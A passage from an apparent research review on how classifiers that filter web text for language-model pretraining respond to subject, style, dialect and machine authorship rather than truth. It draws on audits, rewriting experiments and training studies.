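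The comparison also covers only news, and unreliable outlets generally imitate the style of reliable ones. Despite the null result, the filter could therefore still make the web pool more accurate overall by removing adverts for miracle cures. But the result does suggest that this filter offers little protection against falsehoods that look like journalism. One article from an unreliable outlet, which claimed that the German government had begun starving unvaccinated people to death by pressing shops to turn them away, scored 0.93. Another, which combined official birth statistics with hints that a global elite wants to reduce the population, scored 0.98. The second article also shows why it is difficult to label even a single document true or false.

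### Subject and format in other filters

The GPT-3 filter is old, and a different reference set could give different results. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) compares ten filters on a much wider range of websites. It uses 10.3 million sites that have a page describing the owner, and extracts the owner's interests, occupation and location from that page. It then runs the filters on one other page chosen at random from each site. Four of the filters are classifiers with different reference sets, one is a perplexity filter like CCNet's, one is a set of hand-written rules, and four are language detectors.

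The team sorted the sites into 50 topics and checked which topics had the largest shares of their pages in the top and bottom tenths of scores. If topic made no difference, each topic would have 10 percent of its pages in each tenth.

| Reference set | Topic with most pages in the top tenth | Topic with most pages in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit (as for GPT-3) | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
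| Pages linked from Reddit | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning and other services, 22% |
| Wikipedia, scored by perplexity | Law, 24% | Women's fashion, 24% |

The topics that score highest are largely those common in the reference sets. Reddit users and Wikipedia editors link to a lot of news, so classifiers with those reference sets gave news sites high scores. Occupations followed the same pattern. With GPT-3's reference set, 38 percent of correspondents' pages scored in the top tenth, while 33 percent of home inspectors' pages scored in the bottom tenth. Home inspectors' pages may well be accurate, but they don't much resemble encyclopedia articles, novels or pages popular on Reddit.

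The two filters based on Wikipedia alone ranked topics differently, with a correlation of only 0.38. This fits the theory of the ideal score, in which the two designs can rank the same pages differently.

Lucy and colleagues found that filters generally favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages. They had expected the reverse, because organisations can afford editors. The hand-written rules, for example, removed 28.3 percent of organisations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals'. Even within the same topic, every filter except the classifier that used pages cited by Wikipedia removed more of the organisations' pages, which tended to be shorter and more repetitive. This result bears on the argument that editing makes text both polished and accurate. It is some evidence against the idea that filters pick up editorial care, though having the money for an editor is a crude sign of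 careful work.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) audited the two influential classifiers of 2024, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. They had a large language model label each page in a sample with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, trained small models to imitate the labels, and used those models to label a pool of 200 billion tokens of web text. They then compared the whole pool with the pages that each classifier scored highest.

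Both classifiers raised the share of pages about politics, health, history, and science and technology, as well as the share of knowledge articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. The FineWeb-Edu classifier changed the mix of topics more, while the DCLM classifier raised the shares of a larger number of formats. The DCLM classifier also kept by far the most pages about entertainment and games, and the most comment sections and creative writing, which fits its reference set, drawn partly from chatty Reddit explanations.

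A filter can change how many false claims a model is trained on without responding to truth, because it changes the mix of subjects. Health and politics attract a good deal of misinformation. If pages on these subjects contain more false claims than the average web page, raising their share could lower the dataset's accuracy, even if the filter keeps true and false pages within each subject at equal rates. Raising the share of academic writing would probably have the opposite effect. Wettig and colleagues did not measure either change in accuracy.

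They did measure how much of each filter's benefit comes from the change in mix. They drew pages from the pool at random, but in the proportions of topics and formats that a classifier had selected, and trained models with one billion parameters on the result. These are the average scores on nine standard tests:

| Training text | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered pool | 51.6 | 51.6 |
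| Random pages in the classifier's mix | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| Pages that the classifier selected | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| Share of the gain that the mix reproduced | 84% | 35% |

Most of the FineWeb-Edu filter's benefit on these tests came from its choice of subjects and formats. Any preference it has for more accurate pages within a subject added little to the scores. The DCLM classifier's choices within each subject and format mattered much more.

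The FineWeb-Edu classifier still selects strongly within subjects and formats. Wettig and colleagues measured how well each model predicted held-out text. The model trained on the unfiltered pool had a perplexity of 12.1, the one trained on random pages in the FineWeb-Edu mix had 12.9, and the one trained on the classifier's own selection had 14.7. The classifier's selection must therefore differ from the pool in some way that topic and format do not capture. Wettig and colleagues give misspellings and factual errors as examples of what their categories leave out, so the remaining difference could include accuracy, but it could just as well be fluency, layout or reading level.

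The two classifiers also disagree about individual pages. Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, ran the DCLM classifier over FineWeb-Edu and the English part of mC4, a lightly filtered multilingual dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, mC4 averaged 0.02 and FineWeb-Edu averaged 0.11, which is still close to the bottom.

Neither Lucy and colleagues nor Wettig and colleagues compared reliable outlets with unreliable ones, so their audits don't show whether the null result for GPT-3's filter also holds for the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, or for the combination of classifiers behind Nemotron-CC.

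### Word lists and harm filters

Some filters are designed to remove offensive text rather than low-quality text, and audits of them show how poorly a simple proxy can match its target. C4, Google's older web dataset, leaves out every document that contains any word on a list of obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) recreated C4 with and without this step and examined what the list had removed.

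The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed, probably because a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word. The GPT-3 filter gives longer articles higher scores, so the two kinds of filter have opposite effects on document length, though neither targets it.

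Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The team read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22 percent of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 percent of those that mentioned "gay".

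They also estimated each document's dialect with a model that other researchers had built from tweets. The word list removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. These rates are approximate, because a model built from tweets may misjudge longer web pages. Neither dialect nor the presence of an obscene word determines whether a document's claims are true, so the filter can remove accurate documents, such as a medical page about sexual health.

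Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, checked whether quality filters remove harmful text as a side effect. They took web pages from August 2024, picked out sentences that mention a well-known person, and ran seven filters over them. Five were harm filters (two word lists and three toxicity classifiers), and two were quality classifiers of the GPT-3 type, one with Wikipedia as its reference set and one with OpenWebText.

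Both quality classifiers were more likely to keep sentences that a harm filter had flagged than other sentences. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85 percent of all sentences and 90.5 percent of the flagged ones (the paper's text gives 93.5 percent). The OpenWebText classifier kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69.3 percent of the flagged ones, so flagged sentences' share of the text was about a quarter larger after filtering.

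The word lists may partly explain this result. The five most frequently matched entries on one list included "slave" and "married to", so many of the flagged sentences were probably ordinary history or biography, which are common in encyclopedias and newspapers. The harm filters also gave conflicting results, with one toxicity classifier flagging only 35.8 percent of the sentences that another flagged. Despite these weaknesses, the audit gives no evidence that selecting for resemblance to Wikipedia or popular web pages also removes harmful text.

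The two kinds of filter also differed in which gender they removed more often. One word list dropped 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men, partly because many of the women were pornographic actors. The OpenWebText classifier dropped 33.1 percent of the mentions of Western women and 44.6 percent of those of Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier do not explain why the classifier dropped a larger share of the mentions of men.

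### Unreliable sites in filtered datasets

Other audits look at which websites end up in a dataset. These could show how much text from unreliable publishers gets through a filter, but existing counts mostly cover the largest sites.

Dodge and colleagues found that the largest single source of text in C4 was Google's patent website, and that Wikipedia, large newspapers and scientific publishers were also near the top. Patent offices do not vouch for the claims in patents the way scientific journals are supposed to vouch for the claims in papers. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so much of their text was probably machine-translated, and some had first gone through software that reads scanned pages, which introduces errors that were not in the original. Dodge and colleagues also estimated that 92 percent of C4's pages date from the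 nine years before the crawl in 2019. They point out that the truth of many statements depends on when they were made, so a page that was accurate in 2011 may have been out of date before a model learned from it.

OpenWebText matters even more because it serves as a reference set. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1 percent of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75 percent of its documents. The BBC and the Guardian were the largest sources, with about 1.5 percent of the documents each. The Daily Mail ranked ninth, with 58,000 documents, or 0.77 percent. English Wikipedia's editors decided in 2017 that the Daily Mail was generally unreliable as a source. A reference set that combines Wikipedia with OpenWebText therefore includes a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors advise against citing. Dodge and colleagues report that a 2020 paper by Gehman and colleagues examined fake news in OpenWebText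 in depth. A classifier trained on such a reference set receives no signal about which of its positive examples are wrong.

The popularity of unreliable sites gives only a rough idea of how much unreliable text a crawl contains. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), a study of how news sites restrict web crawlers, found 15 misinformation sites among the 10,000 most popular websites. But Dodge and colleagues found little overlap between the 25 most visited sites and the 25 sites that supply the most text to C4.

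The number of websites would also make a full count difficult. In the web pool that Wettig and colleagues studied, about 18,500 sites had more than 1,000 documents each, and another 14.7 million sites had fewer. Some developers filter with lists of reliable and unreliable outlets, but these lists cover mainly news. They could be used to make a count for news outlets, but they would leave out most small sites, including those that might sell miracle cures.

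### Languages other than English

Filters can treat languages unequally before a quality classifier runs. In the audit by Lucy and colleagues, one language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English-language website from East Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages also contained Chinese text, and on others the detector mistook names of products, people and places for a foreign language. Smaller languages often have little text to filter. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), mC4 contains 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 of Javanese, and its text in smaller languages is much noisier.

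Developers who lack good reference text in one language sometimes use a reference set from another. Seto and colleagues trained a classifier on the English examples behind the DCLM classifier and used it to select French, German and Chinese pages, relying on an embedding model that gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings in different languages. Models trained on the selected pages did better on tests, but the approach could also favor the subjects that are common in the English reference set. In a related experiment, Seto and colleagues note that FineWeb-Edu has less text than its Chinese counterpart on some of the topics in a Chinese exam. An accurate page on one of those topics may have few equivalents in an English reference set.

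The close agreement that Turki and colleagues found between their Nordic and French classifiers may also come from shared reference sets. A classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan agreed less with the French one (a correlation of 0.71, against 0.88 for the Nordic classifier), although these languages are much closer to French. Turki and colleagues suggest that this classifier learned grammatical patterns that do not quite fit French. But it also had a different set of positive examples, while the Nordic and French classifiers used the same collections, so the choice of reference text may have mattered more than the language.

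Turki and colleagues also read the 25 pages their classifiers scored highest, to confirm that they were informative and well structured, and the 25 scored lowest, to confirm that they were poorly written or uninformative. Such a check can detect a broken filter, but it would not show whether the classifier also gives high scores to well-structured pages that are false.

### Association and cause

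For some purposes, it is enough to know that a filter's decisions correlate with a trait of the documents. If a word list drops 42 percent of the documents in a dialect, the remaining training data will contain less of that dialect, whatever the reason. If a filter keeps reliable and unreliable outlets at nearly the same rate, developers cannot count on it to remove the unreliable ones. But audits of existing documents cannot settle whether a classifier responds to style instead of truth, because that is a question about causes and the documents differ in too many ways at once.

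In the school newspaper data, the effects of home values and rural location were no longer statistically significant when Gururangan and colleagues added the Republican share of the 2016 vote to their regression on schools. When they added the students' race instead, the effect of home values again lost significance, but the effect of rural location remained. The classifier's only input is the words of an article, so these variables must be proxies for differences in the articles, such as subject or length, which the regression left out.

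Features of the text raise the same difficulty. Opinion pieces with first- or second-person pronouns scored 0.05 lower, but the cause may be the pronouns or the personal stories that tend to accompany them. The TOEFL essays are closer to an experiment, because all the candidates did the same task and only the statement they were given differed. But a different statement changes both what people write about and how they write.

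Anyone who can run a classifier can test it more directly by changing one thing in a text and scoring it again. The article about Germany starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93. Someone could score one version with its claims corrected and the wording otherwise unchanged, and another that makes the original claims in a rambling forum post. If only the second version scored lower, the classifier would be responding to how that article was written rather than whether it was true.

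## Rewriting experiments: the same content in a different style

If a classifier gives a page a higher score after only its style has been changed, the style must have caused the difference. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) ran this test on 100,000 pages drawn at random from FineWeb.

### Ordinary web pages rewritten in Wikipedia style

A large language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrote each page in the style of a Wikipedia article. Its instructions were to keep every fact, even inessential ones, to keep exact dates, places and names, to add nothing, and to stay within 10 percent of the original length. The FineWeb-Edu classifier then scored both versions, as did two Nvidia classifiers from the Nemotron-CC project, which imitate different teacher models (Mixtral and Nemotron-4).

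| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Gain | Pages that rose past the threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 | 6% |
| Nvidia, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 | over 7% |
| Nvidia, Nemotron-4 ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 | 5% |

The last column comes from the body of the paper, but in the abstract Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report about 7 percent for the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The July 2026 proceedings version has the same mismatch. The difference hardly affects the conclusion.

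The gain was only 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 5, and most pages stayed far below the threshold. But the FineWeb-Edu filter keeps only about 9 percent of FineWeb's tokens, and rewriting all of FineWeb this way would let through another 6 percent of pages. That is an increase of more than half, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts tokens and the other counts pages. At a threshold of 4, the FineWeb-Edu classifier would still admit about 1 percent of the pages because of the rewriting. This was the worst result of the three classifiers, although its average score had risen the least.

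One of the published examples is a customer's first-person review of a tea with chocolate chips in it. The rewritten version has a heading and calls the writer "the user", but reports the same steeping times and flavours. Its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3, so the rewritten review would have entered the dataset. In another example, a blogger invites readers to reply to a haiku. The rewriting removed a "lol" and a smiley and added the heading "Haiku Series and Interactive Engagement", and the score rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A third page, a classroom exercise on binary code, already had a high score, so the change of style made little difference (4.17 before and 4.15 after).

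Rewriting also changed the content slightly. In the binary code example, Qwen added a closing sentence recommending the exercise to educators, although the instructions forbade it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz accept that automatic rewriting introduces inaccuracies, and treat their figures as approximate. But only the new style of the tea review could explain its gain of more than two points.

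The three classifiers are also not fully independent, because they all use the same embedding model, which has 110 million parameters. Their agreement is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one particular teacher model, but a different embedding model might respond more or less to style. The experiment did not include the DCLM classifier, which uses word counts and has a more conversational reference set. A Wikipedia-style rewrite might even lower a page's DCLM score.

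### The effect across subjects

This experiment, unlike the audits, compares each page with its own rewrite, so subject cannot explain a difference in score. To test whether the effect was limited to certain subjects, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted FineWeb into 26 subject domains with another Nvidia classifier, took 20,000 pages from each, and repeated the experiment with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The average score rose in all 26 domains.

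The effect was large for some topics. Among pages on books and literature, nearly three quarters of the rewritten versions scored higher than the median original.

Subject also affected the scores. Science pages were among the highest-scoring in either style, and a threshold of 3 or 4 would heavily over-represent some domains. In their audit, Wettig and colleagues had found the same preference for certain topics, along with strong selection within each topic that they could not explain. Presentation accounts for at least part of that selection, since the rewriting experiment showed that it alone can move a page across the threshold.

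### Human raters and the teacher model

A small classifier could have learned this preference from its teacher model's ratings or acquired it by failing to reproduce them accurately. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz therefore had master's students on a language-processing course score 100 documents using the FineWeb-Edu prompt, with three students rating each document. The human scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is closely related to FineWeb-Edu's teacher model. They conclude that a significant part of the classifiers' shortcomings comes from the teacher's ratings.

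The size of this gap is hard to generalise because of how the researchers chose the documents. They took those whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, which are likely to be unusual pages, and then drew a sample from them with the model's ratings spread evenly over the scale.

An even spread can produce a gap by itself. Suppose that over the whole web both humans and the model give an average rating of 1.2, with the same spread, and that their ratings correlate at 0.7. (The numbers are illustrative, though 1.2 is close to the mean score of FineWeb pages.) A sample spread evenly from 0 to 5 has an average model rating of 2.5. The average human rating to expect for the same pages is

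1.2 + 0.7 × (2.5 − 1.2) = 2.1

which is 0.4 points lower, even though neither rater is more generous than the other. The reason is that an even spread includes far more highly rated pages than the web does, and some of those got their high ratings through the model's errors. About half of the 0.77 could have arisen in this way.

A teacher model can rate pages too high without favoring any style. If it rated every page 0.77 points too high, the ranking of pages would stay the same, and developers could correct the error by raising the threshold. Tracing the preference for style to the teacher would require humans and the model to rate both the original and rewritten versions of each page. If rewriting raised the model's ratings more than the humans', the teacher would be at least partly responsible.

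Some of the preference comes from the FineWeb-Edu prompt, which rewards clear and well-organised writing. A model that followed the prompt correctly would rate some pages higher after a rewrite. But a page needs key concepts from school curricula to earn the third point, and the review of a cup of tea has none in either version, so a score of 2.76 is too high by the prompt's criteria.

### Style bias in models used as judges

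Researchers have studied the same kind of error in judges, the language models that grade other models' answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports an earlier finding by Wu and Aji that judges preferred eloquent but less accurate answers and justified the choice by praising the surface of the text. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) cites similar reports of judges that favour an authoritative tone and fluent style unrelated to correctness. It sorts judges' biases into 12 types and measures each one only on cases that the judge had originally decided correctly, which keeps a judge that is merely bad at the task from looking biased.

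Stronger models have less of this weakness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a collection of paired answers in which one answer follows the instructions better. One test added the same harmless padding to answers to measure how much length alone changed the judges' verdicts. The measured bias was 0.547 for a small model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. A newer teacher model would therefore probably pass on less style bias than the 2024 model used for FineWeb-Edu, though some would remain. This evidence comes from one dataset and one group of models, and padding is only one feature of style.

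These results apply only partly to quality filters. A judge usually compares two answers to the same question, whereas a teacher model rates a single web page against a written scale. The teacher model has no question to check the page against, so its ratings may depend more on how the page is written.

Style can affect human ratings too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports an earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and model judges. The students who rated the 100 documents may have shared some of the teacher's stylistic preference, in which case comparing the teacher's ratings with theirs would understate that preference.

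### Scores for machine-written text

Qwen wrote all the new versions, so the pages became machine-written as well as more like Wikipedia. Either change could have raised the scores.

A preference for machine-written text would reverse an older pattern, in which text that looked machine-written was usually clumsy. *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020) found that detectors of machine-written text were good at finding bad web pages. Across half a billion pages, they picked out machine translations, essay farms and pages stuffed with keywords for search engines.

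More recent classifiers often learn from machine-written text as the model of good writing. GneissWeb's own classifier is the clearest case. Of its 200,000 positive examples, 190,000 were machine-written, and Emami Gohari and colleagues describe all 200,000 negative examples as web pages with low educational ratings. If people wrote all the web pages, a classifier that only detected machine-written text would sort 390,000 of the 400,000 examples correctly, or 97.5 percent, so the training does little to make the classifier learn anything else. The DCLM classifier has a milder version of the same problem, because a language model generated the instruction data in its reference set, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025).

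The FineWeb-Edu classifier learned from ratings of real web pages, so it has no such built-in reason to favour machine-written text, but it still gives some of that text high scores. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, presents SYNTH, a training corpus that language models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The team scored 100 English documents from each of six collections, including SYNTH. For each document, they averaged the classifier's scores over up to four 512-token stretches, so that later parts counted too. Each collection's average has a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 0.15 points.

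| Collection | Mean educational score | Difference from FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH (machine-written) | 2.23 | +1.02 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 1.72 | +0.51 |
| Wikipedia | 1.64 | +0.43 |
| Common Corpus | 1.49 | +0.28 |
| FinePDFs (text from PDF files) | 1.34 | +0.13 |
| FineWeb | 1.21 | 0 |

The team ran this test to check that another model's high ratings for SYNTH were not just due to encyclopedic style, and found Wikipedia's middling score reassuring. But Wikipedia still scored 0.43 above ordinary web text. In the other experiment, Wikipedia-style rewriting raised the average FineWeb page from 1.19 to 1.49, about two thirds of the way to the 1.64 of real Wikipedia articles, without making the pages' subject matter more encyclopedic. That fraction is rough, because the two studies scored documents slightly differently and the Wikipedia average comes from only 100 articles.

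SYNTH's lead of 0.59 over Wikipedia is harder to interpret, because format and subject could explain much of it and machine authorship may explain none. SYNTH's documents consist of a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer, which is a teaching format. Most of its source articles come from a list of subjects that Wikipedia's editors consider vital, while a random Wikipedia article is more likely to be about a minor footballer or a small village.

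Developers sometimes treat high scores for machine-written text as a sign that a classifier works. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) trained a new classifier to reproduce FineWeb-Edu scores in about a hundred languages. To test it, they had a Qwen model write encyclopedia-like text in eight languages and checked that the classifier could tell this text from ordinary web pages, including in languages it was not trained on. They assumed the machine-written text was higher quality. A classifier that responded only to fluent, encyclopedic style would also have passed.

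The same team got its training scores by running English classifiers on machine translations of non-English pages. It instructed the translation model to preserve each page's formatting, style and even its errors. Without that instruction, the model might have polished the pages and raised their scores.

Training a classifier with fluent text as negative examples can make it less dependent on fluency. Turki and colleagues scored web pages with an ordinary classifier, took those between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which tended to be well written but of little use, and trained a second classifier to reject them. For French, the average test score of a model trained on the filtered text rose from 40.9 to 41.7 percent. The benefit is uncertain because a different random sample of training examples for the classifier could shift the French result by as much. The method also targets text with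 little information, and a fluent page full of false claims could still look informative.

People may also favour machine-written prose. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that readers tended to favour machine-written text when they could not clearly tell it from human writing, and preferred the human writing when they could.

Having Qwen also rewrite the same pages as chatty blog posts would separate the two explanations. If the blog posts scored higher than the original pages, the classifiers would be responding to something in machine-written text generally, and if they scored lower, to the encyclopedic style.

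### Whether rewriting makes a page better

One could argue that the rewritten pages score higher because rewriting improved them. Web pages contain repetition, stray menu items and broken sentences, which a rewrite removes. The classifiers also process only the first 512 tokens, so a rewrite that opens with the substance puts more of it in the part they score.

Training experiments give the reply a good deal of support. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on various mixtures and averaged their scores on 12 tests. A model trained only on FineWeb pages with educational scores of 4 or 5 averaged 11.82. Replacing half of that text with Wikipedia-style rewrites raised the average to 13.14. More surprisingly, replacing half with tutorials rewritten from pages that scored 0 or 1 raised it to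 12.99. Repeated runs varied by at most about 0.5, so both gains are probably real. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that, in German, models trained only on rewrites of low-scoring pages did about as well as models trained on pages that had originally scored higher. The rewrites were about 13 percent shorter than the originals, and the developers think the missing text was mostly repetitive, colloquial or uninformative.

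The quality of the source page still mattered after rewriting. In the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, tutorials made from high-scoring pages gave an average of 14.30, against 12.99 for tutorials made from low-scoring pages, when the other half of the data was the same high-scoring text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) also found that better source pages led to better rewrites. The original educational scores therefore reflected, in part, content that remained after the style changed.

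So the classifiers' higher scores for rewritten pages are partly justified, if quality means usefulness for training. But removing clutter cannot explain every case. The tea review had almost no clutter, and the length limit left little room for cutting, yet its score rose by 2.24 points. Rewriting also leaves a page's claims unchanged, so an advert for a miracle cure might become tidier and more useful for learning grammar while still promising the cure.

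If 6 percent of pages contain material that the FineWeb-Edu classifier would accept in a tidier form, the filter is discarding that material because of its presentation. This could include the cook's casual but correct explanation of boiling water.

### Changing the facts and keeping the style

The rewriting experiment measures the effect of style and leaves the effect of truth unmeasured. A classifier could respond to both. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not run the matching control, in which the style stays fixed and the facts change. A full design would score four versions of every page, like the four sentences about boiling water at the start. Write FT for the score of the formal true version, FF for formal false, IT for informal true and IF for informal false. Then

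effect of style = ½ [(FT − IT) + (FF − IF)]

effect of truth = ½ [(FT − FF) + (IT − IF)]

Both effects would be measured in points of the same score, so they could be compared directly. With 100,000 pages, the experiment could detect a tiny effect of truth. If the difference in score between a page's true and false versions typically varied by 0.3 points from page to page, the average difference would be accurate to about 0.001 points.

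Replacing Canberra with Sydney changes the words as well as the truth of a statement, and a classifier might have a higher weight for one city's name. To separate the two effects, the same replacement should be made on pages about Australia's capital, where it makes a true statement false, and on pages about its largest city, where it makes a false statement true. Averaging the score difference between the true and false versions over equal numbers of both kinds of page roughly cancels the effect of the names and leaves the effect of truth. The edits must also fall within the first 512 tokens, because the classifier doesn't receive any text after that.

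Work on model judges already includes a test of this kind. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists insensitivity to factual errors as a separate bias, and gives the example of an answer with a subtle mistake that scores well because it is worded confidently. Much of the material for testing a quality classifier also exists. Adeola's test passages come with altered copies and faithful rewrites, so the FineWeb-Edu classifier could score all three versions to show how much the score changes from the original to the altered copy and from the original to the rewrite, after allowing for the greater length of the rewrites.

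## Training experiments: what filtered data do to the model

Developers will use a classifier if models trained on the text it selects do better on tests, whatever the classifier responds to. To make this case for FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues trained models that differed only in their data. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu.

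### Gains on exam questions

The filtered text gave large gains on tests of school and university knowledge. The score rose from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects on which guessing gives 25 percent. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it rose from 46 to 57 percent. Penedo and colleagues also report a clear gain on OpenBookQA, another science test, but give no figure. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next best open dataset on this test, needed 300 billion.

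*TBDFiltering* (2026) reports a similar benefit from using the FineWeb-Edu prompt in a different filter. The team trained Gemma 3 models on 172 billion tokens from three web datasets, and those trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight tests than those trained on random samples.

These models did gain factual knowledge, since the right answer to a science question is a true statement. But the gain doesn't show that the filter removed false pages, because a model also learns more science from a dataset with more science pages. Wettig and colleagues had traced most of the filter's gain on their own tests to the mix of subjects and formats it selected.

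Penedo and colleagues also found that the model trained on the filtered data, FineWeb-Edu, predicted Wikipedia and academic papers better than the FineWeb model did, but predicted general web text, Reddit, and tweets in African American English less well. They chose a threshold of 3 as a compromise between performance on the knowledge tests and on others such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

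### Filters that are too strict

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Leo Gao had already found a limit to the benefits of filtering in 2021, with the kind of classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Gao trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on six filtered samples of Common Crawl. The samples differed in the exponent of GPT-3's random selection rule, which OpenAI had set to 9 and Gao set to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 8. The loosest filter discarded 41 percent of documents and the strictest 93 percent. Every sample was 40 gigabytes, so stricter filtering did not reduce the amount of training text.

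Average accuracy on 13 tests first rose and then fell as the filter tightened. Several tests were too noisy to show a trend, but most of the others followed the same pattern. On almost every test, the strictest filter was not the best. GPT-3's own filter was stricter than any of the six tested here.

Gao attributed the decline to Goodhart's law and suggested that a strict filter selects documents that only superficially resemble good ones. Independent, normally distributed errors in the score would only have slowed the improvement, so the decline probably had a more systematic cause. A second experiment suggests that the filter was removing whole kinds of text.

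Gao trained another classifier to tell books from OpenWebText and ran it over the filtered samples. The share of book-like documents stayed level until the filter was discarding about 60 percent of documents, and then dropped sharply. If the filter favoured good writing in general, that share should have risen as the filter became stricter. Documents resembling the abstracts in PubMed, an index of medical research, began to disappear even earlier. Such pages are probably more reliable about medicine than the average web page, so the stricter filters may have removed some of the pool's most accurate medical text.

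### Better scores, worse fit to the reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues found that a strict filter often moves the training text further from the filter's own reference set, not closer to it as one would expect.

Their web pool was RedPajama-V2, which has 32 trillion tokens. They trained classifiers with five reference sets, including the pair behind the DCLM classifier, a collection of instructions and answers called OpenOrca, and the questions of ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC. For each classifier, they trained models with 350 million parameters on different top-scoring shares of the pool, always keeping enough text to avoid repeating any. They then measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy and its loss on the reference set. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so a lower loss means better predictions.

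Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, but it dipped at the strictest setting when the reference set was mathematical web pages. For four of the five reference sets, loss on the reference text fell at first and then rose. With OpenOrca and with KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-heavy text, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than models trained on the unfiltered pool. Accuracy and loss improved together only when ARC-Easy was itself the reference set.

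The explanation starts from the ratio r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_web(x), by which an ideal classifier ranks documents. A filter with cut-off τ keeps the documents for which r(x) ≥ τ. If Z is the share of the pool that passes, the probability of drawing document x from the filtered text is

p_kept(x) = p_web(x) / Z when r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

The definition of r gives p_web(x) = p_ref(x) / r(x). Substituting this into the first equation gives

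p_kept(x) = w(x) · p_ref(x), where w(x) = 1 / (Z · r(x)) when r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

The filtered text is therefore a reweighted version of the reference set. Any reference document whose ratio is below the cut-off gets a weight of zero, even though it belongs to the reference set. An invented example with three kinds of text shows the effect:

| Kind of text | Share of web pool | Share of reference set | Ratio r | Share of kept text, τ = 1 | Share of kept text, τ = 3 |
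|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal posts | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| How-to guides | 15% | 30% | 2 | 75% | 0% |
| Textbook exercises | 5% | 30% | 6 | 25% | 100% |

Personal posts make up 40 percent of this reference set, but both filters remove them all because they make up an even larger share of the web. The stricter filter also removes the how-to guides, although the reference set has as many guides as exercises. A model trained only on exercises would predict most of the reference set badly.

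For a model that has learned its training text perfectly,

loss on the reference set = H(p_ref) + KL(p_ref ‖ p_kept)

H is the unpredictability of the reference text, which the filter can't change. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the kept text is from the reference text. In theory, it becomes infinite if the filter completely removes any kind of reference text. In practice, classifiers make mistakes and models can partly predict text unlike their training data, so the measured loss rises by a finite amount.

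To check this account, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter tightened, the loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring parts and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring ones. The highest-scoring parts also resembled the ARC-Easy questions most. Further training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved the ARC-Easy score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but the same amount of training on the whole collection did not.

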